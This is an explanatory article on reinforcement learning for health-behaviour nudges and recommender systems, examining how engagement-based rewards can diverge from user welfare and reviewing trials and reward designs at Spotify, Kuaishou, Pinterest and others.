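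*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the next trial, ADAPT, which is planned to follow 75 people for 36 weeks, starting in autumn 2026. ADAPT uses a very different reward from earlier trials, a weekly questionnaire score for how participants feel about being active, because people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up. Each score covers twelve decisions, which makes it harder to work out which suggestion helped.

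The ADAPT algorithm also represents burden in more detail than a count of recent prompts. A badly timed suggestion may lead someone to open the app less, not wear the tracker or skip a survey. In the model, these are signs that the person finds the system less useful, which worsens their feelings about exercise a week after that. The benefit of a suggestion can therefore show up in the next weekly score, while the harm takes at least two weeks to affect the score.

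Asking people how they feel is itself an interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats each question as an action that may have negative effects later. In simulations that were built from HeartSteps data and gave questions a negative effect, an algorithm that learned when to send questions earned less reward at first than one that never sent any, but later gained reward faster.

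These trials are too small to detect modest effects on daily activity. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial at Google, which enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days. One group got no nudges and the other three got one a day. The app chose the nudge at random for the first of these three groups, from answers to a survey about barriers to exercise for the second, and with a contextual bandit for the third. The table shows the change in daily steps relative to the group without nudges.

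| How the app chose the daily nudge | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +78 | +63 |
| From the survey | +58 | +75 |
| Contextual bandit | +296 | +210 |

Only the bandit's gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers had named four comparisons at month 2 as their primary test, including the bandit against each of the other kinds of nudge, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. The evidence that the bandit works better than no nudges is therefore stronger than the evidence that it still works better than random nudges by the second month.

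The gain of 210 steps is roughly two minutes of walking, less than 4 per cent of the participants' starting average of 5,618. Armento Lee and colleagues argue that even 200 to 300 extra steps a day could improve health across a large population if people sustained them. The analysis covered only the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and recorded enough steps in each month, so it leaves out anyone who stopped wearing the tracker early. In the 2026 journal version, Armento Lee and colleagues say that long-term retention remains a challenge.

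### Brushing teeth and answering calls

Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush, using data from a toothbrush with sensors. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), Trella, Zhang and colleagues wanted a simple algorithm that still accounted for how a prompt affects later ones. They put the delayed effect into the reward, which credits brushing and subtracts a penalty for prompting someone who has recently had many prompts. HeartSteps estimates that penalty from a model of the future, whereas the Oralytics designers had to set its size in advance. An overly large penalty would make the policy withhold useful reminders, and a very small one would make it almost ignore a prompt's delayed effect.

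The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each enrolled for 70 days, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). Randomising the prompts allows researchers to estimate their immediate effect, but because everyone received the app, the trial cannot show whether people brushed better over ten weeks than they would have without Oralytics. A randomised controlled trial is meant to answer that question and aims to enrol 230 adults from three community clinics in California, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*.

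A prompt also has to arrive at the right time, and people who sincerely choose a goal can still be wrong about when they need help with it. Before the first trial began, participants gave their usual morning and evening brushing times for weekdays and weekends. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that the system never updated those times, so anyone whose routine changed, or who had misjudged it, could get prompts at the wrong moment.

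Timing is also the problem in Kilkari, an Indian programme that sends weekly voice messages about maternal health to more than 10 million mothers. It calls at random times and tries up to nine more times if nobody answers. *Learning to Call* (2025) reports a field trial of a bandit that learns when each mother is likely to pick up, partly from other mothers' responses. The bandit improved message delivery compared with random timing. The interests of the programme and the mothers coincide fairly well here, since a call at a good time also spares the mother repeat attempts.

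In a related programme, mMitra, about 22 per cent of women drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026). Health workers can phone only a limited number of them each week, so a system named SAHELI chooses whom to call. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that SAHELI's designers had until then optimised and judged it only by how much women listened to the messages, which does not directly measure health. An earlier trial gave some reason to trust this proxy, as it had linked the messages to better knowledge of infant care and to birth weight. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) has since reported that the AI-scheduled calls also improved health behaviours.

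### Learning when to suggest a break

Many media platforms let people set a reminder to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose having the system learn when to suggest one. *Learning to Take a Break*, a workshop abstract of the same work, calls the two quantities in their model drive and interest. Drive is how often the user comes back, and interest is a limited resource that use depletes. The two interact like predators and prey. Drive grows while interest is plentiful, but the increased use depletes interest, so drive collapses and interest then recovers.

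Let D be drive, I interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and p the share of the user's requests that the system answers with a break prompt instead of an item:

rate of change of D = b × I × D × (1 − p) − a × D

rate of change of I = c × I × (1 − I) − k × I × D × (1 − p)

Here b is the pull of the recommendations, a is the rate at which drive fades without them, c is how fast interest recovers, and k is how fast use wears it down. A break suspends both the pull and the wear. For a given p, the system settles at a steady level of drive:

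D = (c/k) × [1/(1 − p)] × [1 − (a/b)/(1 − p)]

This is highest when p = 1 − 2a/b, or when p = 0 if that is negative. The system should therefore suggest breaks only to users for whom the pull is more than twice the rate of fading. If b is four times a, it should answer half of all requests by suggesting a break. Drive then rises from 0.75c/k to c/k, so the user comes back a third more often. The number of items shown falls from 0.75c/k to 0.5c/k, because half the requests now bring no item.

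The objective is still long-term engagement, which Saig and Rosenfeld define as the number of interactions. A user whose b is only 1.5 times a gets no break prompts, even if they want to stop, because breaks would reduce their use. A user who wants to open the app less often may get breaks that lead them to open it more often. The close connection that Saig and Rosenfeld assume between long-term engagement and well-being does not hold for people who keep returning against their own better judgement.

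To fit the model, the system tries a few break rates on small groups, predicts how often each user would return at each rate, and calculates the best rate for that user. In a simulation based on film ratings, this raised long-term engagement by 5.98 per cent compared with never suggesting breaks. Engagement was also 5.74 per cent higher than under a simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold, even though the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, the simple rule did harm. The simulated users followed a version of the model's own equations, and the experiment included no real users.

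### Whose goal it is

If a platform replaced the user's own reminder with this policy, the user would lose the only part of the arrangement they control. Health apps leave more to the user, but the user seldom chooses the reward. HeartSteps participants volunteered to be more active and picked the times of day for suggestions, but the researchers chose to measure activity by steps in the next half hour. Someone who ignores a suggestion to walk and swims that evening has worked toward their own goal, but the algorithm receives no reward.

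It is also hard to tell when a user no longer wants help. ADAPT participants can temporarily switch suggestions off, which leaves the algorithm only the null action. This is a better safeguard than inferring annoyance from behaviour, because someone who has formed a walking habit and no longer needs the app may also stop opening it and skip the surveys. The algorithm would treat that success as a loss of usefulness and favour choices that keep the person involved. A company that sells trackers also has a commercial reason to treat such disengagement as a failure.

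Asking users directly helps only if the question is specific. In the PEARL exit survey, 77.6 per cent of respondents in the bandit group said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family starting a fitness journey, but 48.9 per cent of respondents in the group that received no nudges said the same. Much of the approval was evidently for the idea of nudges rather than the experience of getting them daily.

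The small effects make this uncertainty more important, because if a prompt brings a person two extra minutes of walking a day, even a little irritation could leave them worse off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a re-analysis of the first HeartSteps trial that compared long-run policies. The re-analysis could not establish that sending suggestions only at home or work increased activity, or that it worked better than sending them at every available moment. PEARL could not show which users would have been better off with fewer nudges, because its bandit had to send one every day.

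## How long-term engagement can rise while users lose

Over a long horizon, a policy gets a lower return if it annoys users so much that they leave. But that return is still a sum of engagement, so a later visit counts the same whether the user is glad of it or regrets it.

Suppose each short video a user watches takes time they could have spent on something worth 1 to them. If they watch ten videos worth 1.5 each, engagement, measured in videos watched, is 10 and their welfare gain is 5. The platform then adds twenty tempting videos worth 0.5 each, and the user watches those too. Engagement triples to 30, but each extra video leaves the user 0.5 worse off, so welfare falls from +5 to −5, and they would have been better off not opening the app. If the system is trained on long-term engagement, this loss will affect its training only if the user stops coming back.

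### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model why someone would watch the extra twenty. They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may wish the host would move the bowl. A host who goes only by what the guest ate will refill it. The platform in their model is designed to make its users happy and has no profit motive, so any harm comes from misreading users' behaviour.

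The model splits the user into two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, but each item takes time worth W. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self responds only to the item just seen. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

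A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, getting nothing from them and losing W each time. Adding the two parts gives

expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows what to expect from a session and stays away if the expected welfare is negative.

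With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the first part of the session matches the ten good videos above. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, because the user stays away | 0 |

Engagement rises by half while the user's gain falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero gain. The model is not specific to reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a policy that counted future visits would avoid the last row, where the user quits, and settle on the row above, where the user is only just willing to return.

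Moreish content can also be more valuable, as when a gripping series is a good one. Welfare then rises with engagement at first and falls later. Engagement can also rise while welfare falls without any temptation, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever engagement and welfare peak at different content, the more engaging content is either more moreish, or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

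### When return visits reveal the loss

In the table, return visits don't fall before the user quits, because the user's alternative is worth the same every day. Real users have better alternatives on some days than on others. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions with fewer visits are a sign of moreish content.

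How clear the sign is depends on the alternatives. In the example, a session yields 15 units of value however long it lasts, so the user visits only when W times the session length is at most 15. The next table extends the example to two users whose W varies from day to day, spread evenly over a range.

| Range of W | Items per session | Days with a visit | Items per day | Welfare per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
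| 0.5 to 1.5 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 15 | 100% | 15 | 3.8 |

The first user often has something better to do, and skips half the visits when sessions get longer. Training on total engagement would favour the shorter sessions, which are also better for this user. The second user visits every day even when sessions get longer, so the same training would favour the longer sessions and halve this user's welfare. Counting return visits therefore protects people with good alternatives better than people who are bored or lonely.

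Both users also know what a session will be like. In the opening example, someone who foresaw a loss of 5 would not come back. To think the visit worthwhile, they would have to expect fewer than ten of the twenty tempting videos, which means underestimating the session by more than a third. People do underestimate their use, but *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the average error at only about 4 per cent. Misprediction alone would therefore rarely hide a loss this large.

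### How habit hides it

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2020 experiment also measured habit and self-control. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Cutting their use had made it easier to keep it low, as habit formation predicts.

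A reinforcement learning system with a longer horizon gets credit for the habits it creates. Suppose habit works equally strongly in the other direction, and a more tempting feed adds 56 minutes a day for three weeks. An objective that covers only those three weeks counts 56. One that includes the next six weeks, without discounting, counts 56 + 19 + 12 = 87, or 55 per cent more. The extra credit is the same whether the habit is one the user values, such as practising a language, or one the user would like to break.

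Allcott and colleagues gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Using it was optional, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool, which they would have had little reason to do if they were content with their own use.

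Using an economic model that included both treatments, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. Restating the results in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. More importantly for recommender systems, the experiment did not change any app's algorithm, so it can't show how much of the 31 per cent came from recommendations and how much from friends, boredom or having a phone within reach.

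A habit can hide a loss by making the alternative to the app worse. In the opening example, the thirty videos are worth 25 in total to the user, and the time each one takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere, so watching them leaves the user 5 worse off. If a habit makes the user restless without the app, that time might be worth only 0.8 per video. The alternative is then worth 24, so the user comes back willingly and the visit looks like a sign of satisfaction.

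People also begin some visits without much thought. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of videos that friends share inside other apps, which reach people before they can reflect and refuse. Notifications may work the same way. If so, a system that is rewarded for visits can bring people back on days when they would otherwise have decided to stay away.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated habit and recommendation together. The simulated user learns by reinforcement, partly by repeating whatever has been rewarding and partly by planning ahead. The recommender is a set of simpler bandit algorithms, which gain a point when the user accepts a recommendation and lose one when the user rejects it. Most users for whom the content was highly addictive ended up choosing short-term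 rewards too often, while users for whom most of it was not addictive gradually left.

The researchers then replaced half of the recommender with a module that was rewarded when users avoided content and penalized when sessions ran long. Addictive behaviour became less common, but many users eventually left the platform. When both modules were updated after every interaction, more users settled between these extremes, making short visits and also doing other things. The researchers had built the harmful after-effects of long sessions into the simulation, so it shows how a user could become trapped but not how often this happens.

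### Temptation and the choice to recommend nothing

A system that can take the null action has a further way to help, according to Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*. Their model gives each option an enrichment, meaning the value that the user gets from it, and a temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score:

score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

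Here λ (lambda) is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. One of the researchers ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They later watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Some invented options for a user with λ = 0.4 show how the best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise be doing.

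| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the platform | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Drama on the platform | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

If the user would otherwise be scrolling, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because scrolling has the higher score. Recommending the drama raises the user's enrichment from 1 to 5. But if the user was about to study, the drama lowers it from 9 to 5, so the system should recommend nothing. The engagement log would record the drama as an equal success in both cases.

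Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform which knew all these values, and how likely each alternative was, could do no better than a greedy rule that recommends whatever has the highest expected enrichment in the current round. Planning ahead therefore adds nothing in this model if the platform has the right objective. The result depends on leaving out habit and fatigue, which make today's choice affect tomorrow's, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that short horizons are what make recommenders bad for people. In tests on synthetic data and film ratings, the method outperformed recommenders that ignored temptation, but the researchers did not try it on live users.

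### Experiments on real feeds

The field evidence comes from feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement. It shows how far engagement can diverge from users' own judgements, but none of it compares how reinforcement-learning and myopic policies affect users' welfare.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking with 806 users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users viewed the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

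Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets made them angrier. In its own experiments, Twitter had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. Users were therefore spending time on a selection of political tweets that they said they liked less.

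Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of their welfare. When Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by these preferences, the feeds became less angry and less partisan. But they became less partisan almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment in which William Brady and colleagues changed the feeds of 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. One group's feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another's showed the newest first, and a third's reduced the influence of extreme users. The engagement feed contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed, but it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or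 shared. After the election, users in the third group reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a similar result from a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). Showing people a larger number of hostile political posts made them sadder and angrier, but showing more or fewer had no significant effect on reposts and favourites. Some content that upsets users may therefore bring a platform little engagement.

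In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. The change in opinions may be a preference shift, but it is not in itself a loss of welfare.

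The largest of these experiments found little evidence that moving away from engagement ranking makes users happier. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, but users reported somewhat worse experiences and their well-being did not detectably change. Most of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a feed gave people what they would choose on reflection.

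An experiment on a large short-video platform comes closest to the interventions that notification systems make. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of short videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended.

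Luo and colleagues trace this to the recommender's learning. It had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. Those users' responses to the reminders gave it new data, and it kept recommending related videos after the campaign. The researchers describe this as a correction that matched content to users better. That may be right, but users who stayed up watching celebrity videos when they had meant to sleep would produce the same data.

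### The case for engagement

People mostly use what they like, so engagement is related to value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, the value per item is always within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content for the user takes ten items a session, their formula limits the user's loss to about 1.2, compared with a possible gain of about 5.

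*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* provides direct evidence that personalised ranking can benefit people. In a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, customers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more than those who saw a uniform list of bestsellers. Although the retailer's algorithm put some weight on profit, the rankings substantially raised consumer surplus, the value of purchases to buyers beyond what they pay. The proposed explanation is that the retailer gains in the long run from keeping its customers. Uğurel and Yabe note that the gains were uneven.

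The surplus estimate comes from a model of what customers searched for and bought, so it relies on the assumption that choices reveal value. That assumption is more plausible for a purchase, where people compare prices before paying, than for a free video that plays automatically.

People can overuse a service and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems reduce welfare by about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents for each hour of excess use, at 48 excess minutes a day. The total for the United States is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the consumer surplus from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Paying people to cut their use improved an index of well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant effect on happiness or depression.

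These averages are less reassuring when a system personalises its decisions, because the people who lose 100 minutes a day to poor self-control may also be the ones whose use rises most when content becomes more tempting. If so, a policy trained to maximise total engagement would get the largest gains by targeting them.

Defenders of engagement also point out that users leave services that annoy them, but changes in use are hard to interpret. According to *Bonsai* (2025), Meta's 2020 experiments with partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Users may have found those feeds less useful or just easier to stop using.

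Kleinberg and colleagues suggest putting breaks into the feed to tell whether people continue because they value the content or on impulse. A break gives people a chance to reflect on whether to continue. Those who are still getting something from the session will mostly carry on, and those who were continuing on impulse will leave. If many leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. However, as with Saig and Rosenfeld's break prompts, a policy trained on engagement would offer breaks only to people whose use the breaks increased.

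## Choosing a reward that counts both the user and the business

Training pushes a policy towards whatever its reward measures, so serving both the user and the business requires signals about both. The easiest signals to record arrive within seconds but reveal little about the user's welfare. Better signals of welfare arrive late or come from very few users.

| Signal | What it captures | When it arrives | How a policy can score well without helping anyone |
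|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Whether a title or offer appealed | Seconds | Pick misleading titles |
| Watch time | Whether an item held attention | Minutes | Favour items that are long or hard to stop watching |
| Return visits | Whether the user came back | Days to months | Build habits, or spread one useful thing over several visits |
| Opt-outs, as a penalty | Annoyance strong enough to act on | Often weeks | Send more to people who never change their settings |
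| Predicted survey answers | How users would say they felt | At once, after the model has learned from real answers | Favour items that the model overrates |
| Goals users state | What users want to achieve | Weeks or months | Push whichever part of the goal is easiest to record |

Opt-outs are rare, so their effect on the policy depends on the size of the penalty. A notification might have a 3 per cent chance of being opened and a 0.02 per cent chance of making the user switch notifications off. With a reward of 1 for an open and a penalty of 100 for an opt-out, sending it is worth 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the policy sends it. With a penalty of 200, sending it is worth −0.01, so the policy does not send it. A penalty of 100 suits a company that expects to lose a hundred future opens when someone opts out, but it does not count the irritation of users who stay subscribed.

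Stated goals come closest to a user's considered judgement. Engineers still need a proxy for progress toward them. The HeartSteps researchers, for example, counted steps in the next half hour. The large platforms discussed below mostly use the other five signals.

### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed 2 million people who rarely visited a large Google platform. Five months later, only 2.3 per cent had become frequent visitors. In a ten-month analysis, that change took a median of 14 weeks. A system rewarded only for such changes would get almost no feedback, and each success would follow months of recommendations, any of which might have helped.

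Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe three difficulties they met at Spotify. One is that a recommendation's effect on long-term listening is hard to measure. Suppose a good podcast recommendation adds one minute to a person's listening over 60 days, while total listening varies between people with a standard deviation of 1,000 minutes. An experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

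Another difficulty is attribution. If someone discovers a podcast on the home page and still listens two months later, the credit could belong to the first recommendation, to later reminders, or to a playlist that came before both. The first recommendation may be worth little unless the app shows the podcast again. This creates a coordination problem, because separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimises its own immediate results.

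### Valuing a podcast by the habit it starts

Spotify predicted only how often a user would return to the recommended show, rather than everything the user would do, which removes most of the noise. If listening to that one show has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the experiment above needs about 6,300 people per group instead of 16 million. In Maystre and colleagues' own offline tests, their structured model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic method.

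For shows that a user has never tried, the system ranks by

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

The second factor covers roughly the next 60 days. A show with a 10 per cent chance of a first listen and one expected return day scores 0.20. A show with a 6 per cent chance and five expected return days scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though users are less likely to try it.

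To estimate return days, the engineers took users who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and modeled how their tastes related to how often they came back. They included discoveries made anywhere in the app, which assumes that a listener who finds a show through a banner will form the same habit as one who searched for it. The live test supported this assumption because predicted and actual return days matched closely.

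The method also assumes that recommending one show affects listening only to that show, so it leaves out the possibility that a poor recommendation annoys someone into closing the app. That omission may be tolerable for a banner on a page the user has already opened, but not for a notification system.

In the first live test, each user saw one recommendation on the home page. For 37 per cent of users, all the policies under test picked the same show. Among the rest, fewer people tried the recommended show under the long-term policy than under a policy that maximised first listens. But over 60 days, the long-term policy increased minutes spent with the show by 81 per cent and days spent with it by 32 per cent.

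A nine-week test on a row of podcast recommendations measured the effect on the whole app. Total podcast listening in the eighth week rose by 1.7 per cent, and 5.4 per cent more users found a show they played on at least three days for at least two hours in total. The increase in listening is much smaller than 81 per cent because it covers all podcasts, including those the row never recommended. It is also better evidence that the policy added podcast listening instead of moving it between shows, although some of the extra time may have come from music.

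This is strong evidence that first listens poorly predict lasting use, which matters to the business. It is weaker evidence that the score reflects value to users. Returning to a show for weeks is a better sign of value than trying it once, but the score counts a day of listening the same whether the listener chose the show or let it play out of habit.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can return to a podcast, but on a short-video app they seldom return to a particular video, so an engineer designing the reward would have to decide how much each video contributed to the user's next visit. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a study with the video app Kuaishou, replaced this with an easier judgement, in which a "teacher" compares two stretches of user history and picks the one that went better.

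A neural network then learns a reward for every step that would explain the teacher's choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the network's rewards over the two histories. The network predicts

P(teacher prefers history 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the rewards add up to 3 for the first history and 2 for the second, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first is 73 per cent. If the teacher instead prefers the second, training lowers the rewards along the first history and raises them along the second. After many comparisons, the network can assign a reward to any single recommendation, even though the teacher never scored one. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains on those rewards.

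In their experiments, Xue and colleagues used a script to produce what they call human preferences. The script gave each session a level from 0 to 5, based on how long the session was compared with that user's average or how soon the user came back. For each pair of histories, it marked the one with the higher total as preferred. The network trained on 20,000 pairs labeled this way, so it learned the researchers' own formula for engagement.

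The researchers tested the resulting policy only on logged data. Its estimated score was 21 per cent above the best rival's for session length, 55 per cent for visit frequency and 30 per cent for a mixture of the two. The rival algorithms also had no explicit rewards, so the comparison does not show that a learned reward is better than training directly on the levels the script added up.

The technique would be more useful if users, rather than a script, made the comparisons. They could say which of two past weeks on the app they would rather repeat, and the network would turn their answers into a reward for each recommendation. The script would rank a week higher if someone used the app more and more, even if they wanted to stop.

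### Predicting what users would say

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) included survey answers in the reward on a large, unnamed platform. Their system builds on a method Google had used at YouTube. They compared more than 2 million ratings, from one to five, with how much of each item people had finished. Higher ratings went with higher completion on average, but people who finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings.

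Only about 2 per cent of users answered the surveys, which left one rating for every few thousand engagements. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the rating each user would have given each item, and combined this prediction with engagement in the reward. The survey network uses the policy's internal representation of users and items but cannot change it, so the few, noisy survey answers cannot disrupt the rest of the system.

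In live tests, satisfying experiences became more common and unsatisfying ones less common. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although the new reward did not target either. The revised paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reports the same pattern.

Kuaishou has since put survey answers into live training. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5 per cent of views. Users answer fewer than 2 per cent of these questions, so the system gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. A small separate part of the model learns from the answers, and the main ranking model is then trained to match its output.

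In a week-long test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93 per cent in one part and 0.53 per cent in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 per cent respectively. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both. Users' actual answers are the right check because a policy trained on predicted satisfaction can raise the prediction by choosing items that the prediction model overrates.

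Two doubts remain about what the question measures. Li and colleagues validated it by confirming that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual. But surveys are most useful when answers and behaviour disagree, and agreement on average is little evidence that the answers are accurate in those cases. The question also appears after seven seconds or half the video, and someone could be satisfied with each of thirty videos and still regret the evening. To detect that regret, a platform would have to ask later about the whole session.

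### Early signs of a return

Another way to deal with late rewards is to find early behaviour that predicts them. At Google, Wang and colleagues found that two of the best predictors of more frequent visits were the variety of topics a user watched and how soon the user came back to the home page. In separate experiments, they multiplied the existing reward by a factor based on each predictor. For example, they multiplied an item's reward by 1.65 if it raised the variety score by 0.1, and by 0.61 if it lowered the score by the same amount. Both changes increased visits in live tests.

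However, a predictor need not be a cause. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied infrequent users of the image-sharing site Pinterest, about 4 per cent of whom went on to visit at least three days a week for two weeks. Clicking on many images and sampling many topics at first seemed to predict this change. But when the researchers divided each count by the number of images shown and compared the result with the user's normal rate, both behaviours were associated with a lower chance of the change. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth were still associated with a higher chance.

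Pinterest also added a penalty for images that people opened and left within a second without doing anything else. The first version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were engaging and returning less. A half-second cut-off worked better for them. With separate cut-offs, total time on Pinterest rose by 0.35 per cent in a month-long test, and people hid and reported fewer images.

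When Pinterest extended rewards for deeper sessions to notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11 per cent. Its main measure of success was the number of sessions with at least one action, such as a save, a search or a click. A session therefore counts as successful even if the user follows a notification, searches for something and leaves without finding it.

None of this requires reinforcement learning. Pinterest trains its models to predict the early signs using supervised learning. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranking system at Netflix whose training gives more weight to examples that predict long-term satisfaction. Netflix chose this over full reinforcement learning because it was simpler, more stable and cheaper.

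### Weighted sums and constraints

Even with good signals, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies welfare by a weight w and adds the result to engagement. The table applies three weights to three hypothetical policies.

| Policy | Engagement | Welfare | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2 | Total at w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
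| A | 100 | −5 | **97.5** | 90 | 60 |
| B | 92 | +4 | 94 | **100** | 124 |
| C | 80 | +6 | 83 | 92 | **128** |

Moving from A to B loses 8 units of engagement and gains 9 of welfare, so B scores higher than A when w is above 8/9, or about 0.89. Moving from B to C loses 12 units of engagement and gains 2 of welfare, so C scores higher than B only when w is above 6.

The company can instead set a constraint, such as "welfare not below zero", and pick the policy with the most engagement among those that meet it. This rules out A and selects B, regardless of how much weight anyone would have put on welfare.

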